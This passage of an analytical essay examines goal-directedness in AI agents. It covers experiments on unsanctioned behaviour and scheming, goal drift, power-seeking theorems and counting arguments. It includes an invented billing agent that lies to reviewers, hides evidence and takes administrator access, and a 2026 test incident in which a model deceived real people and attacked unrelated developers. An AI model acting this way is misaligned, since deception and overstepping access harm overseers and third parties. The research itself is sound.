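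The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Exam questions are weak evidence for this, because a model can hardly pursue a goal by answering a chemistry question wrongly. The researchers add that their tasks had clear right answers, and that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Their most relevant result comes from the safety questions, where Claude Sonnet 4 answered differently in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. A strong, stable drive for self-preservation should have produced more consistent answers.

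### Changing the situation

A more direct test for a goal is to change what the agent could gain and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*, collecting 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings they built. In each setting, a model could do something on its own that the people in charge would not approve of, which the researchers call unsanctioned behaviour. For example, a model that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model, and a spam filter can mark a security alert about AI as junk.

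In these settings they varied 12 factors independently. They called six of them strategic, because these should matter to an agent that misbehaves in order to achieve something:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the AI a goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether that goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
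| Whether someone plans to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions about how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Whether misbehaving would have its intended effect | The date |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The label on its reasoning section |

They then fitted a logistic model, which adds up the effects of the factors:

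log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Here b sets the starting rate for a particular model and setting, and each c is the effect of one factor, F. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the researchers could report each effect as an odds ratio. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 4, which raises the rate from 20% to 33%. The same ratio raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and 50% to 67%. Odds ratios make it possible to compare a factor's effect on a model that almost never misbehaves with its effect on one that often does.

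To measure how much the strategic factors explained, the researchers fitted the model with each group of factors alone, with both and with neither. Suppose the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 points, the non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 points if added first and 50 if added second. The average is 55 points, so their share of the total is 55%.

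The actual results were close to this invented example. Among the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors explained slightly over half of what all 12 factors could explain together, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%. Of the four factors with the largest effects, two were strategic (giving the AI a goal, and a conflict between that goal and people's goals) and two were instructions (one about misaligned behaviour and one about independence). More capable models were neither more nor less strategic by this measure.

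The researchers did find some sign that more capable models respond more strongly to goal conflicts, though individual models varied a good deal. The effect was especially large in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, partly because of a setting in which a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification while time ran out. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this could be sensible, since a tense situation is a good reason to check.

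The half share for strategic factors includes cases where the model acts on a goal given in the prompt, so half of the misbehaviour does not necessarily serve a goal of the model's own. The researchers acknowledge that they had to use judgement in sorting the factors, and that they never worked out what the models believed about their situation.

The most informative factor is whether misbehaving would work. In one version of the email setting, for example, the user's calendar shows a meeting with the recipient later that day, so holding back the email would not keep the information from the recipient. An agent that misbehaves to get a result should stop when misbehaving can't achieve it. But this factor had only small effects, so the models resembled a rat that keeps pressing a lever after pressing no longer affects whether food arrives.

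However, Järviniemi and colleagues did not systematically check whether the models had noticed that misbehaving was pointless. A calendar entry is easy to miss, whereas the goal conflicts often ran to several paragraphs. The small effect could come from indifference to results or from careless reading.

The rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use. About 21% of the samples contained unsanctioned behaviour, but the first versions of the settings had typically produced none, and the researchers revised them until some appeared. Such revisions can also bias comparisons. If someone adjusts a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the adjustments were made for the version with the threat. To limit this bias, the researchers tested each revision on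 random combinations of factors. But 75% of their samples contained a goal conflict, so the revisions may have suited those samples best and made the effect of conflict look somewhat larger than it is.

### Putting a goal in the prompt

*SchemeArena* compares agents that have a long-term goal in their instructions with agents that don't. Every agent had an ordinary short task, such as a security audit. For the first group, the instructions also included a goal, such as making sure that the agent's own deployment would continue, but gave no hint about how to achieve it.

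An automated monitor flagged scheming in 21.71% to 31.93% of runs without the long-term goal, depending on the model. Adding one sentence about the goal roughly tripled the rate, to 74.43% for OpenAI's o1, 75.65% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 79.05% for Qwen3-32B and 81.20% for Qwen3-8B.

The high rates are partly due to how the scenarios were selected. The benchmark's designers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in an earlier version, which contained both the goal and a hint to pursue it. The comparison between the two conditions is still useful because both used the same scenarios.

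The baseline matters more for the question of hidden goals, since nobody had given those agents a goal beyond their task. *SchemeArena* interprets it as evidence that agents can work out misaligned strategies from their role and tools alone. But the check on the monitor gives this little support. Compared with human judgements of 250 runs, the monitor had an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% (the share of flagged runs that were scheming) and a recall of 100% (the share of scheming runs that it flagged). With perfect recall, accuracy and precision can both be 83.03% only if the monitor also flagged every run that the human judges had found innocent. The check therefore doesn't show that the monitor can recognize innocent behaviour, and much of the baseline could consist of false alarms.

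In most of the cases that the monitor flagged, the agent was pursuing a goal that the prompt had given it, even when it did so deceptively. In Carlsmith's terms, these agents have something like a goal slot, which a single sentence can fill.

### How hard agents try

An agent can accept a goal and still pursue it halfheartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses the abilities it has:

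goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the model could average 17.5 cm if it measured as carefully as it can. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

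To test how carefully a model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task of estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured that carefully. Most of the eight models did worse than their simulated results on at least some tasks, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

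Models that tried hard on one task tended to try hard on the others, so effort seems to be a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. But the score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly. A model with a low score could therefore have little drive to complete the tower, or it could be strongly pursuing another goal, such as brevity.

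Experiments can sometimes identify what draws an agent away from its goal. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some of the grids that GPT-OSS-20B had to cross. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key every time and went on to the goal. Without the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short routes passed the key, the model picked it up in 67% of runs.

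The model's errors favor keys too strongly to be random. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, a key triggers a contextual heuristic that pulls the model away from the goal it was given.

This does not explain every wasted move. In the grids without keys, the researchers used probes to decode the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal with an inaccurate map, but an observer who looked only at the moves might have concluded that its goal was weak.

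### Drifting away from a goal

Over a longer task, an agent may stop pursuing the goal it started with. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed a model to minimize carbon emissions, for example, while sending it emails and news stories that pressured it to make money. If the model put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent. With more forceful instructions, the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

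Drift was worse in another version, where the model had to pursue profit for a while so that it could reduce emissions later, and then switch back. The longer it had pursued profit, the less completely it returned to the original goal. Models were also more likely to hold on to the wrong shares than to buy new ones.

Arike and colleagues tested two explanations for the drift. The first was that the original instructions were too far back in the text. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most models drifted much less. The second was that the models were copying their own past behaviour. The researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, and the more nonsense there was, the worse the models did afterwards. The researchers consider this only suggestive because most of the supporting correlations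 were not statistically significant.

If they are right, drift resembles an animal's habits under the proposal that those habits come from repetition rather than reward. But the model's repetitions are in its context and its weights don't change, so the habit should disappear when the conversation ends.

Newer models resist pressure better but can still pick up this kind of habit. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment and found that every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal, apart from minor fluctuations. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Several continued the drift, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across all versions of the test.

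After a long phase of reducing emissions, some of the other agents recognized that the goal had changed to profit and put new money into profitable companies. But they failed to sell the low-emission shares they already held, although their instructions were to use the whole budget.

Menon and colleagues also changed the instructions partway through a run without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new goal, which suggests that reasoning can interrupt this kind of pattern, at least in some models.

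Training can also give a model preferences that compete with its instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and 12 tasks in a row. One rule told the agent to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code argued against doing so. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. When the rule instead required the check and the comments recommended skipping it, the same model showed little drift.

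Here a cue in the surroundings seems to activate a value from training that overrides the prompt. But some of the comments looked like notices from a security reviewer or a legal department, and a conscientious employee might also follow such a notice over an older rule. Saebo and colleagues found a similar but weaker tendency in some models without any comments, though their own check suggested that many of those violations were failures to follow the rule, not decisions to break it. Models also don't all lean the same way; under pressure, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting users' privacy.

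Even without outside pressure, agents can drift from a goal by pursuing a means to it instead. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching for information they have already found, and teams in which the agent that checks answers rejects correct ones because its role is to let nothing doubtful through. In both cases, a planning call continues to direct behaviour after it should have ended.

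In the experiments in *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off as conversations continued, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. Reminders would do little for an agent that had secretly adopted another goal, so their effect fits better with a goal that depends on what is prominent in the text.

### Whose description of the goal?

All these measurements depend on someone deciding what the agent's goal is and what pursuing it would look like. Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, therefore treat a score as a description of how well an observer's model fits the agent. They imagine two mice competing for cheese. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. Walking away can be evidence for or against the mouse wanting the cheese, depending on what the observer assumes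 about the mouse's beliefs.

This problem occurs in the experiments. A model that keeps its old shares has drifted only if the observer counts failing to sell as a departure from the goal. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, many of the moves that were wrong in the real grid look right on the map decoded from the model. Some of the Claude 4.5 models in the UK tests said that they might be in a test, so an observer can't be sure whether they were responding to the situation or to their suspicion that it was artificial.

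Still, an experiment can favour one observer's model over another, as moving the cheese would for a single mouse. An agent that wants only to reach the far square should ignore a useless key. A model that includes an attraction to keys does better because it predicts the agent's detours towards them.

### Three ways to read the evidence

These agents might be hybrids, with the prompt as one source of goals among several. They might have a single goal that they pursue weakly or clumsily. Or they might be playing a role, meaning that the model works out from the text what sort of character is acting and continues as that character would. The main findings fit these readings to different degrees:

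| Finding | Hybrid | Weak single goal | Role taken from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated goal roughly triples the rate of apparent scheming | The prompt fills the goal slot | Fits if the single goal is to follow the prompt | The text now describes a schemer |
| Misbehaviour hardly depends on whether it would work | Cues trigger it, not results | Fits only if the models missed the point | The story matters more than the outcome |
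| A model walks toward a useless key | Keys have a learned attraction | Hard to explain, since the errors lean one way | Characters in games collect keys |
| A model continues another agent's drift | Earlier actions act as a cue | Fits only if the model misread its instructions | It continues the character so far |
| A model drifts toward security more than away from it | Training created a drive | Fits if the goal is broad enough to include security | A responsible assistant would do this |

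A single weak goal is the worst explanation of what these agents do. A weak goal should make an agent slow, careless or erratic, which could account for much of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured. It doesn't explain why errors lean toward keys, security or whatever another agent was doing before. A goal as broad as being a good assistant could fit these errors, but almost any behaviour can count as an attempt to reach such a goal, so the explanation no longer predicts much.

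The role reading explains very well why the prompt has so much influence. It can also explain why Claude Sonnet 4's answers about disconnection change, since the model might settle on a slightly different character each time. It explains the coding agents less well. Their instructions described an employee who skips a security check, and GPT-5 mini ended up refusing to be that employee. The model may have been playing a more responsible character it had learned in training, but a character that comes from training, reappears in many settings and overrides the prompt is hard to distinguish from a set of drives.

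The two readings may therefore describe the same agent. The prompt could determine which character the model plays, and the character could determine which drives are active. Researchers could distinguish the two readings by changing the role and keeping the cue. For instance, they could tell the model that it was playing a careless programmer in a story and see whether comments about security still changed its code. The pull toward security would belong to the role if it disappeared with the responsible character, but it would be better called a drive of the model itself if it persisted in every role.

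On present evidence, language-model agents seem best described as hybrids that get their goals largely from the prompt, with trained preferences that change those goals when something in the situation activates them. This judgement applies to models from 2024 and 2025. The most capable models in the UK tests were from the same generation as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and developers have since released stronger models that work on much longer tasks.

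A rare hidden goal would be hard to find in any of these data. Behavior averaged over hundreds of thousands of samples can appear to come from a mixture of cues and instructions even if a few samples have a different cause. An agent that was scheming in Carlsmith's sense would also have reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test. *SchemeArena* did not follow agents from one session to the next, so it can't show whether an agent would write itself a note and act on it a week later.

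## How a short planning call can produce deception or power-seeking

One drive and one planning call are enough to give an agent a reason to lie, if the call ends before the consequences of the lie begin. The agent doesn't need notes to itself or a goal that lasts a week.

Suppose an AI agent tests a company's billing software and writes a report on each new version. It has a drive to get its reports accepted. A reviewer has returned the latest report because a test is missing, and the drive calls the planner. The planner finds that the agent can either run the test and revise the report, or skip the test and write that it found no faults.

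### One lie about one report

Let acceptance be worth 10 (all the numbers here are invented). The honest revision has a 0.6 chance of acceptance, since the test may turn up a fault, and the false statement has a 0.9 chance. There is also a 0.3 chance that an audit next month will expose the false statement. Exposure would cost the agent 20, as much as two accepted reports. The planner's values are then:

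honest revision = 0.6 × 10 = 6

false statement, if the call ends before the audit = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false statement, if the call includes the audit = 9 − 0.3 × 20 = 3

With the same drive and world model, the agent lies if it plans only as far as the reviewer's decision and tells the truth if it plans as far as the audit. When it lies, it may know that audits happen but not use that knowledge, like someone who drives to work on a public holiday.

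The company could prevent this lie by holding the audit before the reviewer decides, so that the planning call includes the risk of exposure. But if the chance of exposure fell below 0.15, the agent would still lie even when the call included the audit, so looking further ahead makes it honest only if audits catch lies often enough.

The planner's horizon can also be gradual. If the agent discounts later results by a factor of 0.9 per step, an audit n steps away subtracts 6 × 0.9ⁿ from the value of lying. Lying becomes the better option when that amount is below 3, which happens when the audit is seven or more steps away.

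A short call could also take the audit into account without planning far enough ahead to reach it. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, the planner relies on stored values for everything beyond its horizon. If audits have often caught the agent before, it may have learned a value of about −6 for having a false report on file, in which case the short call will reject the lie. An agent that has never faced an audit will not have learned this value.

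A contextual heuristic for honesty can change this result by subtracting 4 from any plan that involves a false statement. In the short call, lying is then worth 9 − 4 = 5 and the honest revision is still worth 6, so the agent runs the test. This works only where the context triggers the heuristic. Perhaps the agent learned it in conversations where people asked direct questions. It then becomes active if the reviewer asks "Did you run the test?", but it may not if the report form only has a box marked "tests complete". If it stays inactive, lying is worth 9 again.

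Higher stakes can also outweigh a heuristic of fixed strength. If acceptance were worth 20, the honest revision would be worth 12 and the lie 18 − 4 = 14, so the planner would choose the lie. A heuristic that kept the planner from considering the lie at all would not have this weakness.

### Access that pays off later

The agent could also ask for, or quietly take, administrator access to the test computers. Getting access takes time and effort worth 5, but adds 3 to the value of every later task. The net gain over n later tasks is 3n − 5, which is −2 for one task, 1 for two, and 25 for ten.

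The table compares the agent's options, assuming it faces the same choice in each task and each lie separately risks exposure. In the last row, access also lets the agent clean up the evidence, which cuts the chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.1.

| What the agent does | One task, audit ignored | One task, audit included | Two tasks, audits included | Ten tasks, audits included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
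| Honest, no extra access | 6 | 6 | 12 | 60 |
| Honest, with access | 4 | 4 | 13 | 85 |
| Lies, no extra access | 9 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Lies, with access | 7 | 1 | 7 | 55 |
| Lies, with access that hides evidence | 7 | 5 | 15 | 95 |

In this example, short planning calls favour lying and long ones favour acquiring power. The last row shows that this pattern doesn't always hold. A planner that looks far enough ahead to foresee exposure can also look for ways to prevent it, in which case a long call favours both lying and acquiring power.

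A hybrid agent may handle ten tasks in ten separate calls. Each call would calculate a loss of 2 and reject the access, although the agent as a whole would have gained 25. Access can also become less worthwhile when the agent's drives change between tasks. If the drive for accepted reports has only an even chance of controlling the second task, the expected gain from access over two tasks, by that drive's standard, is 3 + 1.5 − 5 = −0.5 instead of 1.

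An agent can seek power without planning far ahead, much as a person can hoard useful contacts out of habit. If access has often led to good results, the agent may have learned a stored value for having it, or a drive to get it. A planning call that covers a single task could then produce a plan that leaves the agent with access, and the agent could choose that plan because of the value it places on access.

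### What the power-seeking theorems need from a planner

Alignment researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power, whatever the details of its situation. Alexander Turner, who helped originate shard theory, worked on the best-known results. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) measures the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from that point, on average, across many possible goals. More options generally mean more power, and being shut down leaves an agent with no options.

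Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend those results from agents that choose perfectly to many that don't. In their simplest case, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order gives six goals. Dying to the ghost has the highest value in two of them and a fruit has it in the other four, so most of these goals favour staying alive.

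The general result concerns any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a goal. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some fixed way of swapping values turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such swaps, and they always lead to different settings, then among all the rearrangements of any one setting:

number favouring B ≥ n × number favouring A

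In Pac-Man's case, A is the ghost, B is the two fruits and n is 2. The procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favours the fruits in two of the six orders and is evenly split in the other four, so it never favours the ghost. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome stays alive in four of the six orders. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its setting.

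A general-purpose planner is retargetable almost by definition, since it accepts a wide range of goals. The theorem therefore seems to apply to the planner inside a hybrid, but what it implies depends on what the goals are about. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. If the agent values actions for their own sake, at least four times as many rearrangements of its values favour one of the four fatal actions as favour the ladder. If it values the screen it will see a thousand steps later, most rearrangements favour the ladder, because a living player can reach far more screens.

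A planning call that looks one action ahead is like the first agent, so being retargetable gives it no tendency to stay alive or gain power. The planner also has to be competent. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never found its way out of the game's first room, so changing its reward could not have sent it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable for this reason. Similarly, the billing agent won't seek administrator access if its planner can't work out how to get it.

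Whether an agent seeks power also depends on how much it cares about the future. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves its result about long-run shutdown avoidance for agents that don't discount later rewards. It also shows that an action that increases power for such an agent does the same for one that discounts only slightly. Some of its other results hold at any discount rate, but they require one set of possible futures to contain a relabelled copy of the other. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only insofar as trained agents optimize the reward they were trained on.

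### Why useful power may go unpursued

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) generalizes this idea. An agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. Survival, information and money can all widen an agent's range.

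Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so which choice gives an agent more useful power depends on its goal. Suppose there are four outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. If outcomes the agent likes are worth 1 and all others 0, an agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest gets 1 from the first kind of power and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. A hybrid could have both sorts of drive, such as a fear of one embarrassing audit and a desire for one particular promotion, and would seek different kinds of power depending on which drive called the planner.

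Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its goals won't change and that it will keep maximizing them. A hybrid agent violates this assumption whenever another drive takes over. The argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. An agent rarely has that chance in a planning call that covers only the next half hour.

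Even an agent that would benefit from power may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, admits that money would help with many goals, but not that this would justify robbing a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about survival, which can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says the usual scenarios come from assuming a unitary optimizer, whereas an agent with many values has to make trade-offs.

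These replies fit hybrids well, but they don't cover cases where an agent's other goals are inactive while it plans. Thorstad's other values prevent the bank robbery only if they have some influence while the robbery is under consideration. The billing agent may also have a drive to stay within its instructions, but that drive won't stop it from taking extra access unless something in the situation activates the drive. Having many goals makes an agent safer when the goals can restrain one another within a single call. If only one goal is active in each call, the agent plans without taking the others into account.

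Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make AIs harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case it was a mistake to draw conclusions from the number of states.

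This is a good objection to counting states, but it is weaker against the ordinary reasoning in the billing example, where access gains 25 over ten tasks because it makes each task easier, however we count the outcomes. Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values on paper doesn't show how easily training could have produced the rearranged version. For example, a person who helps an old lady across the road did not come close to wanting to rob her, even though there are more ways to harm her than to help her.

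### From one lie to scheming

A month after the false report, the auditor asks the billing agent for the log of the missing test. This starts a new planning call, whose goal may be only to get through the audit. If the agent replies that a disk failure destroyed the log, it has lied twice. Each lie may have served its own short-lived goal, though someone who reads both statements could easily conclude that the agent had been following one plan all along.

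Deception becomes scheming when the lies serve a hidden goal that lasts across situations. Such a goal could persist from one planning call to the next because the agent itself holds it, because a memory outside the call stores it, or because every context triggers the same drive.

A lasting goal is the most direct route to deception or power-seeking. If the agent wants to control the company's software next year, it can use each planning call to work out what to tell today's reviewer to further that goal. But being good at planning doesn't by itself make a goal last. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals. An agent that drops a goal hasn't failed to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. Gallow, however, finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias toward keeping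 them. In a hybrid, that bias would help a goal last only if the call looked far enough ahead to include a time when the desire might change.

Memory could also carry a plan from one call to the next without any lasting desire. Suppose the agent writes in its working notes, "If asked, say the disk failed. Keep the test computers off the audit list." In a later call, the agent might read this and carry it out, much as Paglieri and colleagues' game-playing agent followed whatever plan was in its context. An overseer can read and delete such notes, unless the agent has hidden them or phrased them innocently. The notes also have little effect if none of the agent's later drives gives it a reason to follow them.

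In the third route, a drive for approval is active in every setting, so each call can work out the same deception afresh without a stored plan or a note. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied a code-writing model that seemed to work out its next task from the prompt in this way. Scheming like this is fragile, because an agent that reached the same deceptive plan in 95% of its calls would have only about a 36% chance of doing so in 20 calls in a row. It would also have trouble keeping its account consistent unless it could see what it had said in the old reports.

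Whatever carries the goal, the agent's other heuristics must not reveal it. The honesty heuristic that didn't activate at the tick box may well activate when an auditor asks a direct question. A schemer would have to keep overcoming that heuristic or avoid the situations that trigger it.

An amnesty could help distinguish a cover-up from scheming. Suppose the company credibly promises not to hold any past false statement against the agent. If the agent lied about the log only to avoid the consequences of its first lie, it no longer has a reason to hide either lie. A schemer might admit to the missing test, since it would no longer be penalized for that, but still conceal why it wanted the access.

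### Counting possible schemers

One common argument that training is likely to produce a schemer again depends on counting. Many different long-term goals could lead an AI to behave well in training as a way of gaining power later, whereas an AI that values good behavior for its own sake needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training seems likely to produce one.

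*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* answers with a parody. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. By the logic of counting, it should have memorized those examples and failed on everything else, because nearly all the functions that fit them give wrong answers elsewhere. Researchers can produce such bad solutions by rewarding a network for failing on new data, but ordinary training avoids them.

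Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from 2026, uses an old puzzle to show the problem with this rule. Draw a random chord across a circle. The chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether "random" applies to the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint. The essay still accepts counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it strays from how developers actually train AIs. Turner now opposes counting arguments too, and considers the two power-seeking papers to be examples of them.

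Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, the view that a trained AI has a separate goal slot that directs everything else. If that view were true, someone might rescue the counting argument by applying indifference only to whatever is fundamental in explaining behaviour, which would perhaps mean counting goals rather than behaviours. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a slot because specializing is usually more efficient. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep a great deal of knowledge that is useless for its present one.

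Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner goal might hardly matter. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second component picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would turn up ones that fool the second component, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't make the system blackmail the hospital's managers. The system's behavior depends as much on which plans it generates as on how it scores them. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AIs at perhaps 0.1% or less.

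Carlsmith replied that counting is a reasonable way to express ignorance. Suppose Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, it would be odd to feel sure that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. Learning that he had earlier chosen golf over a thousand cinemas wouldn't change this much. Anyone who argues from neural networks' success on new data that training disfavours schemers has to say which property training favours and why schemers lack it. A schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously like a network that memorizes.

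Readers of the original essay disagreed along similar lines. One recalled a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always at that end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this. Another replied that such an agent can't scheme, whereas an AI that understood its training could give the right answers whatever its goals were. The crux seems to be whether a mistaken goal shows in behaviour. Varied training can correct a goal that does, but it has little effect on an agent that already has both a hidden goal and the ability to hide it. Still, the coin example suggests that training may correct many bad goals before an agent reaches that stage.

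Carlsmith also thought reductionism left something out. People buy plane tickets to New York because they want to go there, so the goal is part of the explanation. But he agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a thin, descriptive sense. In a separate debate, Belrose called goals "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting behaviour. Replying to a critic of the essay on counting, however, Belrose said its two writers hadn't meant to deny that goals would describe some AIs well. The two sides therefore disagree less about goals than their labels suggest.

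Another alignment researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly agreed with the criticism. He accepted that the first AIs useful enough to transform the world might not have hidden internal goals of the traditional kind. But he thought an AI with a real goal slot would have a serious chance of scheming. He reasoned that such an AI would compute many predictions about the distant future, any of which could become its goal, and relatively few that closely matched its training reward. His argument also assumes that the AI must reason about its training to do well, and that it knows its own goal.

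His most important reply for hybrids is that people sometimes scheme, even in jobs they were chosen for because they behaved well, though it isn't clear that a human mind contains anything like a goal slot. Anyone who argues that AIs won't scheme because they lack a goal slot has to explain why the argument doesn't apply to people.

The human case shows that an agent can scheme without a single goal governing everything it does, though it doesn't show that scheming is likely. A bookkeeper who has stolen from a firm for ten years still gets hungry, wastes whole evenings on television and gives honest directions to strangers. Remembering the false entries and becoming afraid whenever someone asks to see the accounts is enough to keep the deception going.

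## A language model's deception in a 2026 security test

The billing agent and the bookkeeper are invented examples. In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 deceived real people while the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing how well it could hack. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. The Institute and Anthropic investigated using the model's written reasoning and replays of the events, so the case is unusually well documented.

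### The task and the conditions

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a small simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking, in order to measure the most the models could do. Seven models made 122 runs, including 43 by Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

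In 10 of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol, though most were part of one sustained effort. On July 28, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour. The Institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

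Some of the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, making the task nearly impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of 10 runs with this mistake, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. He has a point about the Institute's precautions, but open access explains only why the attack was possible. The mistake doesn't fully explain what the agents did either, because some behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

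### The worst run

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then found that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model searched GitHub for a project that the machine might be installing software from. The project it chose belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

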